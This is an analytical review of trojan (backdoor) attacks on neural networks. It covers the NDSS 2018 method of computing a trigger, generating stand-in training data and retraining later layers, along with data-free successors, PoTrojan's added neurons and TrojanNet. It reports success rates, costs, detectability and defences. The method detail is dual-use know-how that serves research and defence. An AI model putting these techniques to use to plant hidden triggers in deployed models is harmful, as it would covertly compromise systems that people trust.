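Some neurons barely respond however long the search runs. Liu and colleagues noticed that these neurons have unusually small weights connecting them to the neighbouring layers. They therefore choose the best-connected neuron in the layer, the neuron t with the largest value of

Σⱼ |W(j, t)|

where W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron t. Taking absolute values means that strong negative connections count as much as strong positive ones. A neuron could be well connected to the preceding layer but poorly connected further back. Liu and colleagues considered adding up weights over several layers, but found that one was good enough in practice.

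The mask does not appear in this formula, so the rule finds a neuron that is well connected in general, which may not be the one that responds most to the trigger area. In layer FC6 of the face network, the rule selected neuron 81 for all three mask shapes. The search then raised that neuron's activation to between 95 and 129, depending on the shape.

Liu and colleagues compared neuron 81 with a randomly chosen neuron from the same layer. The trigger search raised neuron 81's activation from 0 to 107.06 but left the random neuron's at 0. They then completed the attack with each neuron's trigger. On stamped pictures of people the network had been trained to recognize, the trigger from neuron 81 succeeded 91.6% of the time, and the trigger from the random neuron 47.4%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 71.7% with neuron 81 and 57.3% with the random neuron.

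However, the trigger that had failed to change its neuron's activation still succeeded 99.7% of the time on faces of people the network had not learned to identify. Retraining can evidently teach the network to respond to almost any pattern on an unfamiliar face, and careful neuron selection matters mainly for overriding an identity the network has already learned. The comparison includes only one random neuron, so it does not show how often a random choice would perform this badly.

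The attacker must also choose a layer. In the early convolutional layers, each neuron receives input from only a small part of the picture, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. A neuron close to the output responds to the whole trigger but leaves few weights after it to retrain. Liu and colleagues found that the best layer was usually between these extremes. FC6 is the first layer of the face network in which every neuron is connected to the whole picture, and two more layers of weights follow it.

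### Stand-ins for 2,622 people

The second step replaces the missing training data. For each person B, the program searches for a picture that the network confidently labels "B". The cost is

C(x) = (1 − p(x))²

where p(x) is the network's output for B. There is no mask this time, so every pixel can change. The search could begin from random noise, but Liu and colleagues began from the average of a large number of public face photographs, which shortens it. The attacker therefore does need some data, but it can come from a public collection of other people's faces.

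The finished picture usually looks nothing like B, but it can still replace a photograph of B in retraining. This works because the attacker retrains only the later layers, whose input is the activations that the earlier layers compute from the picture, and the search has produced activations that the network already classifies as B. If retraining includes this picture with the label "B", any weight change that would make the network stop classifying those activations as B increases the error.

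The raw pictures are full of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the retrained network might learn to use as features. To reduce them, the program smooths the picture after each step of the search. It replaces x with the picture y that minimises

½ Σₙ (xₙ − yₙ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ √((yᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − yᵢ,ⱼ)² + (yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − yᵢ,ⱼ)²)

The first sum keeps y close to x. The second, the total variation, adds up how much each pixel differs from its neighbours in the next row and column, so it is zero for a uniform picture and large for a speckled one. The number λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

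The unmodified face network had a clean accuracy of 78.0%. Accuracy fell to 71.4% after retraining on smoothed pictures and 69.7% after retraining on unsmoothed ones, so smoothing prevented only part of the loss. Liu and colleagues describe the difference between the two as 2.7 points, but their own figures differ by 1.7. The attack success rate on people the network had been trained to recognize was slightly lower with smoothing, 98.5% against 98.9%.

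This smoothing makes no sense for text, where neighbouring words have no reason to be similar. Liu and colleagues gave a different rule for a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, in a 2017 technical report that was the first version of their paper. Gradient descent produces numbers that may not match any actual words, so the program replaces them with the real sentence whose numerical representation is closest.

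### Retraining the last layers

The third step is ordinary training with two copies of each stand-in. The clean copy keeps its own label, and the stamped copy gets the target's label. Liu and colleagues' conference slides show an example with four people, where the clean stand-ins are labelled A, B, C and D, and the stamped ones are all labelled D, the target. With one stand-in for each of the 2,622 people in the face network, this makes 5,244 training pictures.

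The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, which saves a lot of computing time. The earlier layers stay unchanged, so the trigger still strongly activates that neuron.

Retraining strengthens the connection from the chosen neuron to the target. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, the weight between them rises from 0.5 to 1, and the trigger raises the neuron's value from 0.1 to 10. The increase in weight adds 5 to the target's score when the trigger is present but only 0.05 when it is absent. Retraining also lowers other weights that lead to the target, so that even small additions don't pull clean pictures towards it. Errors on the clean stand-ins drive this correction.

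### Why the attacker computes the trigger

The same arithmetic explains why Liu and colleagues did not let the attacker use an arbitrary logo. They found that such a logo has a small and fairly even effect on most neurons. Suppose it raises a neuron's activation only from 0.1 to 0.2. To add 5 to the target's score when the logo is present, retraining would have to increase the neuron's weight by 25, which would also add 2.5 to the score of every clean picture. Spreading the change over many neurons would mean altering many weights, all of which also help to recognise ordinary faces.

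*BadNets* had shown that a network can learn to respond to an arbitrary sticker as a trigger when the attacker controls the training and has the real data. The NDSS 2018 attack lacks that data and compensates by computing the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues similarly explain in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, that the stronger connection between trigger and neuron allows an effective backdoor with fewer training samples. Because the trigger is computed, the attacker cannot choose an inconspicuous one, such as a real company's logo in its normal colours.

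A trigger computed to excite an internal neuron worked better than one computed to excite the output for A.J. Buckley directly. Liu and colleagues compared the two using triggers of the same size and transparency. On stamped pictures of people the network was trained to recognize, the internal-neuron trigger succeeded 100% of the time and the output-neuron trigger 18.7%. On stamped pictures of other people, the rates were 100% and 39.7%. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases.

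*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* gives two reasons for building the trigger around an internal neuron instead of the output neuron. The existing connection between the masked pixels and the target output may be so weak that no choice of colours would excite the output neuron, and no layers remain after that neuron for the attacker to retrain. The paper's measurement supports only the second reason. The search raised the output neuron to 0.987 out of a maximum of 1, so suitable colours did exist. But the search used a picture that was blank outside the mask, and in a real photograph the features of the face compete with the trigger.

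Without retraining, a trigger aimed at the output is much like a universal adversarial patch. The gap between 100% and 18.7% therefore reflects both the choice of neuron and the benefit of retraining the network.

### Three designs that failed

Before settling on this method, Liu and colleagues tried others, starting with incremental learning, which adds new abilities to a network without the original data. They continued training the face network on photographs stamped with the trigger from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection, rather than on stand-ins. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%. The trigger succeeded 99% of the time on the public photographs but only 36% of the time on people the network had already been trained to recognize.

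Incremental learning preserves what a network has already learned by keeping weight changes small. Those changes were too small to override a name the network had learned well. The stand-ins solve this problem by allowing larger changes while still penalising those that damage recognition.

Whether 36% counts as failure depends on what the attacker wants. An intruder at the company's front door is likely to be someone the network wasn't trained to recognize, and for such people incremental learning seemed to work 99% of the time. But that figure comes from the same collection of faces that the network had just been trained on, so success on new faces might be lower.

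The next design assumed that the attacker had a small part of the training data, perhaps samples published with the model or public photographs of people known to be in the dataset. Liu and colleagues arranged these pictures into progressively larger sets, each containing the one before, and trained a trojaned network on each set. They then fitted a curve to how the weights changed as the sets grew, and extended it to predict the weights that the full dataset would have produced.

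Liu and colleagues tried to model how weights depend on the amount of training data, using a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential curve. The exponential did best, with at most 64% accuracy on clean pictures and 68% success on stamped ones, while the quadratic reached 1% on both. For the straight line, the paper's text gives 80% on clean pictures and 39% on stamped ones, but its table reverses these figures. The table is more likely to be correct, because 80% on clean pictures would be better than the unmodified network's accuracy. Liu and colleagues concluded that simple curves cannot capture the relationship.

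The last failed design would have let the attacker use any trigger, but it again required part of the training data. The program ran each picture through the network with and without the trigger and looked for neurons whose values changed by more than a threshold on most pictures. It then increased the weights from those neurons to the output labels. The resulting network classified 65% of clean pictures correctly, and the attack succeeded on 64% of pictures stamped with the trigger.

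Starting from a chosen trigger failed because often many neurons responded to it slightly and none responded much more than the rest. The networks in *BadNets* had neurons that responded only to the trigger because they had been trained on it. An untouched network has had no such training, so the attacker has to choose a neuron first and then find a trigger that activates it.

### Later attacks without the training data

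The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* classes the method as a model-specific attack because the attacker tailors the trigger to one network. Later researchers questioned whether the attack needed either the tailored trigger or the training data reconstructed from the model.

Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, pointed out two limits of inverted data. Generating enough of it takes a lot of computation when a network has many labels. The method also works only for classifiers, because the search needs a class to aim for, and networks that generate images or captions don't output classes.

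Their alternative is to collect pictures that need have nothing to do with the network's task. They use the original network f to supply the correct answers for these pictures, and train the trojaned network f′ to minimise

Σ L(f′(x), f(x)) + λ Σ L(f′(x̃), t)

where L measures the difference between two outputs, x is an unrelated picture, x̃ is a picture with the trigger and t is the target. The first sum makes the trojaned network imitate the original on clean pictures, and the second plants the trojan. Without it, a copy of the original network would already be a perfect solution, so the attacker does not need realistic faces to preserve the network's normal behaviour, only inputs on which to compare the two networks.

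In the attack by Lv and colleagues, the trigger can be an ordinary yellow patch. They reported a success rate of nearly 100% on classification tasks and a loss of about 2% in normal performance. Liu and colleagues had written that an arbitrary logo "can hardly work" without the training data. That limitation now seems to apply to retraining on a small set of inverted pictures rather than to data-free attacks in general.

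Two papers from 2024 moved further from the original method. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* also preserves normal behaviour by imitating the original network, and treats model inversion as a possible enhancement. It needs no added pattern. The attacker picks a kind of input in advance, and the network assigns ordinary examples of it to the target class. *Backdoor in Seconds* argues that even fine-tuning may take more resources than some attackers have, and aims to plant the backdoor by editing the model directly, without the original data or any training.

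Researchers have continued to extend data-free attacks. *DarkHash* (2025), for example, applies them to deep hashing, which turns pictures into short codes for fast searching. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao et al. (2024) reported that their attack, DFBA, had a success rate of 100% with a negligible loss of accuracy. They argued that several leading defences provably cannot detect or remove its backdoor under mild assumptions. However, when Tajalli and colleagues measured the backdoor, they found that it left a conspicuous trace in the weights.

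## What did the NDSS 2018 experiments show about success, cost and stealth?

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on five published networks. VGG-Face recognised faces, and the others recognised spoken digits, estimated a person's age range from a photograph, classified sentences as positive or negative, and steered a car in a driving simulator. The trigger was a stamp on the photographs, a short noise in the recordings, five words in the sentences, and a billboard beside the simulated road.

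The experiments measured success on "original" data, from the dataset that came with each network, and on "external" data gathered elsewhere. For the face network, the original data showed people it had been trained to recognise, and the external data showed other people.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss | Success on original data | Success on external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
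| Faces | 78.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech | 99% | 96% | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age | 55.8% | 55.6% | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentences | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Driving | error 0.018 | error 0.018 | none | error 0.393 near the billboard | no test |

The "before" figures are the accuracies Liu and colleagues list plus the loss for each network. They describe the listed accuracies as those of the unmodified networks, but this must be a mistake, because their detailed face results give 78.0% for the original network and 75.4% for the trojaned one, 2.6 points lower. A later experiment, which reports gains over the originals, also implies original accuracies that match the "before" figures for all four classifiers.

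### What the success rates mean

The trigger succeeded about 97% of the time on both kinds of data, averaged over the four classifiers. That fits the "nearly 100%" in the paper's abstract, but some of the individual figures are weaker than they look.

The face network's loss of 2.6 points was the smallest among the three stamp shapes Liu and colleagues tried. With a square stamp, clean accuracy fell by about 6 points, to 71.7%. Liu and colleagues released two trojaned face networks, one using a square stamp and the other a watermark, and two other teams measured them. Wang and colleagues tested them on 10,000 pictures and found clean accuracies of 70.8% and 71.4%, against 77.2% for the unmodified network. *Trembling triggers*, a 2020 study of how changes to the trigger affect the backdoor, used one picture of each of the 2,622 people and found 75% for both, 3 points below the original. A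 loss of 3 to 6 points is therefore more realistic. A user who had only the trojaned copy would not notice the loss, but VGG-Face is public, so a careful user could compare both versions on the same photographs.

For the age network, the 0.2-point loss counts only exact answers. The network chooses among eight age ranges, and researchers in this area often count a neighbouring range as correct too. By that measure, its accuracy fell by 8.5 points, from 89.1% to 80.6%, because the trojan turned many near misses into larger mistakes.

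The sentence network labels each sentence positive or negative, and Liu and colleagues count a success whenever it labels a sentence with the trigger positive, apparently even if the sentence was positive to begin with. If half of the test sentences were positive and stayed that way, a 90.8% success rate would mean that the trigger changed the answer for about 82% of the negative ones. Shorter triggers did worse, with one-word triggers succeeding 75.3% of the time on the original data and three-word triggers 76.6%. Ten-word triggers did no better than five-word ones.

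The driving network outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1, so its performance is measured by error rather than accuracy. After retraining, it turned slightly right whenever the billboard was in view. In the demonstration the car left the track, because each wrong turn put it in a worse position for the next decision. This shows that the attack can work on a network that outputs a number rather than a class. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how many ended off the road, so there is no success rate to compare with those of the other four networks.

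Exciting more neurons weakened the attack on the face network. A square stamp succeeded on 86.8% of the people the network was trained to recognize when one neuron was excited, 81.3% with two, and 53.4% with every neuron in the layer. Exciting every neuron also reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 62.2%. The effect was almost absent in the speech network. Liu and colleagues put this down to its smaller size, since most of its neurons are easy to excite.

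### Days on a laptop

Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on a laptop with a 2.5 GHz Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues add that it had no graphics processor. The times for the three steps, in minutes, were as follows:

| Network | Computing the trigger | Generating stand-in data | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 12.7 | 5,000 | 218 | 5,231 (3.6 days) |
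| Speech | 2.9 | 400 | 21 | 424 (7.1 hours) |
| Age | 2.5 | 350 | 61 | 414 (6.9 hours) |
| Sentences | 0.5 | 100 | 4 | 105 (1.7 hours) |
| Driving | 1 | 100 | 2 | 103 (1.7 hours) |

The paper concludes that the attack can trojan a very complex network within a day. This is true of four of the networks but not of the face recogniser, the only one with thousands of possible answers. Making its stand-in pictures took 96% of the total time. The slides give the more accurate "several days".

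An attacker could shorten this considerably. Each stand-in picture took just under two minutes, and none depends on the others, so five such laptops could have finished them within a day. The stand-ins do not depend on the trigger or the target either, so an attacker who wanted to try a different stamp or impersonate a different person could reuse them and repeat the other two steps in less than four hours. Finding a good layer and stamp may take several such attempts. Retraining takes much longer when the chosen layer is close to the input, but the best layer was never close to the input.

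Liu and colleagues compare their times with the "weeks to months" that original training usually takes. Their 3.6 days is about a quarter of even two weeks, and they used a machine that few people would choose for training a large network. However, they did not time the original training of any of the five networks, and a sentence network with three layers or a driving network with seven probably never needed weeks. The comparison is most convincing for the face network, where the attacker also needed less data. Wang and colleagues list 2,622,000 pictures in its original training set, or 1,000 per person, while the attacker generated one per person.

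### How visible was the stamp?

Transparency is the extent to which the photograph shows through the stamp. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, 0 means a solid stamp and 1 means no stamp at all. They varied it for a square stamp covering 7% of the picture:

| Transparency | Clean accuracy | Success on people the network knew | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
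| 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

A fainter stamp makes the attack less successful but barely changes accuracy on unstamped images. Almost all of the drop in success is for people the network was trained to recognize. A stranger with a faint stamp could still pass as someone else nine times out of ten.

The headline face result does not fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues label its stamp, an Apple logo, as 70% transparent, yet it succeeded on 95.5% of the people the network knew. That result comes from their comparison of stamp shapes, in which the square stamp has a clean accuracy of 71.7% and a success rate of 86.8%, exactly the figures for 30% transparency in the table above. If they changed only the shape, the logo was also 30% transparent, and the "70%" is probably its opacity.

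The rerun in *Trembling triggers* supports the same conclusion. It blended the square stamp into each photograph with a weight of 0.7, making the stamp 70% opaque. The paper describes this as the blending that Liu and colleagues used. The trigger succeeded 89% of the time, close to the 86.8% that Liu and colleagues found for 30% transparency and far above 36.2%. Wang and colleagues report 99.9% for the same network, but they seem to have used a solid stamp, for which Liu and colleagues found 98.8%.

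The difference matters for any claim that the trigger is hard to see. When most of the face showed through the square, the trigger overrode a familiar identity 36.2% of the time, not the 95.5% that a literal reading of the label would suggest. A larger square, covering 10% of the picture, reached only 37.5% to 44.7% in further runs. The label matters less for the age network, whose trigger still succeeded 95.3% of the time at 70% transparency. Liu and colleagues suggest that guessing an age takes fewer features than recognising a person, so fewer features compete with the trigger.

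Making the stamp smaller reduced both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean pictures. A stamp covering 4% of the picture succeeded on 71.5% of known people and reduced clean accuracy to 55.2%, a loss of almost 23 points. One covering 10% succeeded every time and left clean accuracy at 78.0%, the same as the original model's. These tests appear to have used solid stamps, because the stamp covering 7% has the same scores as the solid one above. Liu and colleagues reason that a larger stamp makes stamped and clean pictures easier to tell apart. The attacker therefore has to choose between a stamp that people may notice and a loss of accuracy that a tester may notice. The earlier comparison, in which an internal neuron beat an output neuron by 100% to 18.7%, has the same scores as this largest stamp, so it probably shows the attack under its most favourable conditions.

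With the watermark, which spreads thinly over the whole picture, clean accuracy was 74.8%, better than with the square, but the attack succeeded on only 59.1% of known people. Liu and colleagues think that a thinly spread pattern loses more of its signal in the layers of the face network that keep only the strongest activation in each small region. On strangers, all three shapes succeeded every time.

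Liu and colleagues did not test whether people notice any of these triggers. *BppAttack* (2022) reports such a test for several other attacks, in which patch triggers fooled people only 5.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for its own trigger. The patch tested was not the NDSS stamp, but the stamp is a square 59 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide and is unlikely to do much better. Liu and colleagues say that people can hardly hear the speech trigger, which their slides describe as an "sss" at the start of the recording. This noise succeeded 82.8% of the time on the original data when it lasted 5% of the recording, and every time when it lasted 15%. The billboard is the most natural of the triggers, since drivers expect to see billboards.

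*TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared eight attacks under common conditions. With a three-by-three-pixel trigger at 80% transparency on CIFAR-10, the NDSS method succeeded 91.5% of the time and the *BadNets* method 72.4%. *TROJANZOO*'s version of the NDSS attack retrains the network much as *BadNets* does, so the comparison tests the computed trigger rather than the stand-in data. The result suggests that computing the trigger helps when the trigger has to be faint. The advantage disappeared on larger photographs. On ten ImageNet classes, the NDSS method with a seven-by-seven-pixel trigger at the same transparency succeeded 11.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

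All of these tests added the trigger digitally, in the position the network had learned. *Trembling triggers* found that moving the trigger or covering part of it could greatly reduce its success, and that its inner and upper-left parts mattered most. Sharpening or softening the trigger had almost no effect. Tests with physical triggers in front of a camera gave similar results. An intruder holding up a printed trigger would therefore have to place it fairly accurately, and the success rates in the original paper do not account for this.

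### Scoring higher than the original

A trojaned network would spread more easily if it seemed better than the one it replaced. Liu and colleagues therefore also retrained each network on the public dataset that users would probably test it on. Accuracy on these datasets rose by 1.6 points for faces, 7.9 for age and 0.3 for sentences. They write that all four classifiers outperformed the originals, but the speech network only equalled its original, at 99.0%. They did the same with VGG16 and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers from a model-sharing site, and accuracy on an ImageNet benchmark rose by 2.7 and 0.3 points.

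These gains come from overfitting. The networks were trained on the test pictures and their answers, so a higher score on those pictures does not show that they would do better on new ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue only that the score might mislead a user who checks one public benchmark. That claim is reasonable, but for ethical reasons they uploaded none of these networks, so they did not learn whether anyone would choose them. A user could avoid being misled by testing with private photographs.

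Retraining on the original dataset raised the score but weakened the trojan. On people the face network was trained to recognize, the trigger succeeded 67.2% of the time, down from 95.5% in the main experiment. For the age network, success on original data fell from 100% to 84.9%, and GoogLeNet reached only 66.4%. This version of the attack also departs from the threat model, which assumes the attacker lacks the original dataset, so it applies only where the benchmark is public.

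### From age to gender

Liu and colleagues next tested what happens when a victim reuses a trojaned network for another task. They took an age-recognition network with a trojan in one of its middle layers and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. The last layer was the softmax function, which has no weights, so in practice the victim replaced only one layer.

| Network retrained for gender | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
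|---|---|---|
| From the unmodified age network | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| From the trojaned age network | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The stamp alone lowers the unmodified network's score by about 2 points, and the trojan accounts for a further drop of nearly 19. The clean scores differ by only half a point, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Like the Swedish traffic sign results in *BadNets*, this is good evidence that a trigger can still disturb a network after the victim replaces the classifier.

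But the attacker no longer chooses the answer. The target was an age range, and the new network classifies gender, so Liu and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. With two genders, 56.0% is not far above guessing. The trigger could also produce this figure by pushing nearly every face towards one gender, which would be more useful to an attacker, but the paper does not report which way the mistakes went.

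The trojan's success rate also depended on how much the victim retrained. When Pang and colleagues kept the same classes and trained only a new classifier, the NDSS trojan's success rate fell from 91.5% to 89.6%, but when they retrained the whole network, it fell to 27.1%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean pictures removed most of the trojan from the released face networks.

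### Simplified and blurred pictures

Feature squeezing is a defence against adversarial examples. It simplifies each picture before it reaches the network, to try to destroy any computed pattern while leaving the subject recognisable. The NDSS trigger is also a computed pattern, so Liu and colleagues tried two versions of the defence on the face network, against a square stamp at 30% transparency. They reasoned that the defence fails if it reduces clean accuracy as much as it reduces the attack's success, because nobody would want to use it.

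The first version reduces the number of colours. Photographs normally use 8 bits for each of the red, green and blue values. Cutting this to 3 bits reduced clean accuracy from 71.75% to 69.4% and raised the trigger's success on known people from 83.65% to 86.4%. At 1 bit, clean accuracy fell to 30.4% and the trigger's success rose to 96.65%. The defence fails because reducing the colours removes details of the face but leaves the stamp's strong contrasts.

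The second version replaces each pixel with the median of a small square around it, which blurs the picture. Liu and colleagues also trained the trojaned network on blurred clean pictures with wrong labels, so that applying this defence would reduce the network's accuracy.

| Width of the blurring square | Clean accuracy | Success on known people | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 68.95% | 86.2% | 100% |
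| 2 pixels | 67.75% | 75.5% | 100% |
| 5 pixels | 65.4% | 62.65% | 100% |
| 8 pixels | 59.9% | 52.1% | 98% |

In Liu and colleagues' figures, blurring reduced the attack's success on known people far more than it reduced clean accuracy, although they conclude that success and clean accuracy fell by similar amounts. The widest blur lowered success by 34 points and clean accuracy by 9. Even the lightest blur lowered success by nearly 11 points and clean accuracy by little more than 1. By Liu and colleagues' own standard, blurring was a partly effective defence for people the network knew.

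The extra training achieved little. Without it, the widest blur reduced clean accuracy by about 8 points and attack success by 36, nearly the same tradeoff as with it. The training also lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points before any blurring. The last column gives stronger evidence for the attack. Blurring almost never stopped a stranger from passing as the target, and a blurred stamp still worked on about half of the people the network was trained to recognize.

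### A favourite wrong answer

Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to detect their own attack. A trojaned network is trained to favour one answer, so that answer should appear unusually often among its mistakes. They collected the face network's wrong answers before and after the attack and counted how often each name appeared. The original network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the 2,622 names. In the trojaned network's mistakes, the target name stood out clearly. They reported similar patterns for the other trojaned networks.

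The check takes little work and requires no knowledge of the network's weights. It suits the face network particularly well. A network that is right about 75% of the time makes roughly 650 mistakes on 2,622 photographs. If those mistakes were spread evenly, most names would not appear among them, so a name that appeared dozens of times would be suspicious. A very accurate network makes too few mistakes for this count to be useful, and the mistakes reveal much less in a network with only two possible answers.

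Liu and colleagues do not say whether the wrong answers came from clean pictures, triggered ones or both. If the skew appears only when triggered pictures are included, a buyer who tests the network before use will miss it. The owner of a system already in use might see it, but only after the attacker has used the trigger several times and someone has recognised the answers as wrong. Liu and colleagues also set no threshold for suspicion and did not measure how often a clean network would fail the check. The experiment supports treating the skew as a warning sign, and they claimed only that it could "potentially" detect such attacks.

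## How did PoTrojan add a trojan without changing any existing weight?

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, left the finished network's weights unchanged and added a few neurons that output zero for every input except one the attacker chose in advance. This avoided two problems with the NDSS 2018 attack, which needed days of computing for its largest network and lowered that network's clean accuracy by several points through retraining.

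The attacker may be the company that trained the model, or someone who downloaded it and has no training pictures of the target class. Zou and colleagues assume that customers buy the model as compiled code or built into a chip, so they cannot look inside it.

### Four bits and one extra neuron

Zou and colleagues began with a toy network that converts a four-bit binary number to decimal. It has four inputs, five neurons in its middle layer and one output. For 1111, which is binary for 15, it outputs 14.922.

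They added one neuron to the middle layer and connected it to the four inputs with weights of 1, so that it receives the sum of the bits. Its activation function is a pulse, which outputs 1 when the sum is exactly 4 and 0 otherwise. Only 1111 contains four ones. A payload weight of −1 connects the neuron to the network's output, so for 1111 the output becomes

14.922 + (−1 × 1) = 13.922

which rounds to 14. For the other 15 inputs the neuron adds −1 × 0, and the outputs stay exactly as they were. Zou and colleagues also built a version that sorts the same inputs into 16 classes. There, a large payload weight towards the class for 0 made the network label 1111 as 0.

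The example works because no other input has the same sum. If the neuron fired at a sum of 2, six of the 16 inputs would activate it. In a large network, the neuron adds up many activations with several decimal places, and Zou and colleagues argue that another picture is very unlikely to produce exactly the same sum.

### An exact value or a narrow band

To build the trigger for a real network, the attacker picks a picture and runs it through the network as far as the layer before the new neuron. If that layer's activations are a₁, a₂, … and the new neuron's weights are w₁, w₂, …, the attacker stores the value

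θ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

For any later picture with activations A₁, A₂, …, the neuron receives S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … and outputs 1 only if S = θ.

Ordinary networks do not use pulse functions, so Zou and colleagues also designed a trigger from three neurons with step functions. A step function outputs 1 when the neuron's input reaches a threshold and 0 when it does not. The neuron they call Tri1 has the weights w₁, w₂, … and the threshold θ, so it fires when S ≥ θ. Tri2 has the same weights with their signs reversed and the threshold −(θ + σ), where σ is a small positive number. It fires when

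−S ≥ −(θ + σ)

Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality and gives S ≤ θ + σ. The last neuron, T, receives the outputs of Tri1 and Tri2 and has a threshold so high that it fires only when both of them do. T therefore fires when

θ ≤ S ≤ θ + σ

The trigger picture's sum, θ, lies on the lower edge of this band, so a rounding error that lowered the sum slightly would stop the trojan from firing. An attacker could easily fix this by centring the band on θ. The band is also extremely narrow, since Zou and colleagues set σ to 0.0001. Networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers above 2,048 are more than 0.0002 apart. For sums that large, the three-neuron trigger would be just as strict as the pulse.

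### Wanted inputs minus actual inputs

When the trojan neuron fires, it sends the value 1 to every neuron in the next layer, multiplied by a separate payload weight for each. The attacker chooses these weights so that the next layer receives what it would receive for a picture of the target class:

payload weights = wanted inputs − actual inputs

Suppose the next layer has three neurons. The trigger picture gives them inputs of (2, 5, 1), and a photograph of a folding chair gives them (4, 1, 3). The payload weights are the difference, (2, −4, 2). When the trojan is active, the three neurons receive (4, 1, 3), so the rest of the network computes what it would for the chair.

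An attacker who has one example of the target class can run it through the network and record the inputs that reach the next layer. Without an example, the attacker finds suitable inputs by gradient descent, much as the NDSS attack found pictures. The search adjusts the next layer's inputs instead of pixels until the target class has a probability of 0.99, and the result does not have to resemble a picture.

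### Five trigger pictures in AlexNet and VGG16

Zou and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and VGG16, image classifiers with 8 and 16 layers. They chose five test pictures at random as triggers and built both kinds of trigger for each picture at every layer, for a total of 240 trojans. Every trojan fired on its own trigger picture, and none fired on any of 1,000 other pictures.

No trojan fired by accident on 1,000 pictures, but this rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 0.3%. If a trojan fires by accident with probability p, it stays silent on 1,000 independent pictures with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003. A network that handled a million pictures a day could therefore misfire up to about 3,000 times a day without contradicting the result. Testing 240 trojans does not help much, because all were tested on the same pictures. The design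 is a better reason to expect very few accidents, since it requires a near-exact match for a trojan to fire.

The payloads were less consistent. The table gives the network's average confidence in the target class once the trojan had fired:

| Target class | AlexNet, copied from an example | AlexNet, optimised | VGG16, copied from an example | VGG16, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding chair | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
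| Accordion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reflex camera | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Binoculars | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hook | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

A copied payload reproduces the network's response to the example, even when that response has low confidence. AlexNet gave the chosen photograph of binoculars a probability of only 0.20, so the trojan's output was equally low, while VGG16 recognised the same photograph almost perfectly. Another class may have scored higher than a target at 0.20 or 0.26, and Zou and colleagues do not report whether the target was the network's top answer. An attacker could avoid the problem by checking the example first. The optimised payload is searched for with high confidence as the goal, and its confidence never fell below 0.91. But these results do not quite fit the search's stopping rule, which should have left every confidence within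 about 0.0001 of 0.99.

### What the attacker saves and gives up

Copying a payload requires running the network once on the trigger picture and once on the example, with no retraining. As long as the trojan is inactive, the network's outputs are identical to the original's, so clean accuracy does not fall, which neither *BadNets* nor the NDSS attack could guarantee.

The method's drawback is that only one exact picture triggers the trojan. Zou and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to develop triggers that respond to a feature instead. An intruder could not use such a trojan at the company's front door, because no camera records exactly the same pixel values twice. The trojan suits a system that accepts uploaded files, but resizing or recompressing the picture would still change the sum. Running the network on different hardware might also change it, since computers round intermediate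 results and may add the same numbers in a different order. Fine-tuning the earlier layers would change the activations, so the stored value would no longer match.

A user who can open the model can see the neurons PoTrojan adds, and their pulse or step functions stand out in a modern network. In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) say structural backdoors are usually easiest to detect and remove when the trigger is confined to one neuron or small layer. PoTrojan is therefore most dangerous in the setting its inventors assumed, where the customer cannot inspect the model inside the product.

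### A small network beside the large one

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) removed the dependence on one picture. They trained a separate network of 32 neurons, called TrojanNet, to recognise small black and white patterns, and attached it to the target network. TrojanNet reads only a four-by-four-pixel area at a fixed place, so the attacker can add a pattern there to any picture.

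Of the 65,536 possible patterns, Tang and colleagues used the 4,368 that have exactly five black pixels. They also trained TrojanNet to output all zeros for other patterns and for random patches of real photographs, so that clean pictures don't activate it. Training TrojanNet requires neither the target network nor its training data, so the attacker can train it once and attach it to many models.

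A final layer combines the two networks' outputs:

y = softmax((α·y_trojan + (1 − α)·y_original) / τ)

The attacker sets α between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.7 and TrojanNet assigns a probability of 1 to a class, it adds 0.7 to that class's score, while the original network can add at most 0.3 to any class. If TrojanNet outputs zeros, the classes keep the original network's ranking. Tang and colleagues reported a 100% success rate with no effect on accuracy, even when each class had its own trigger.

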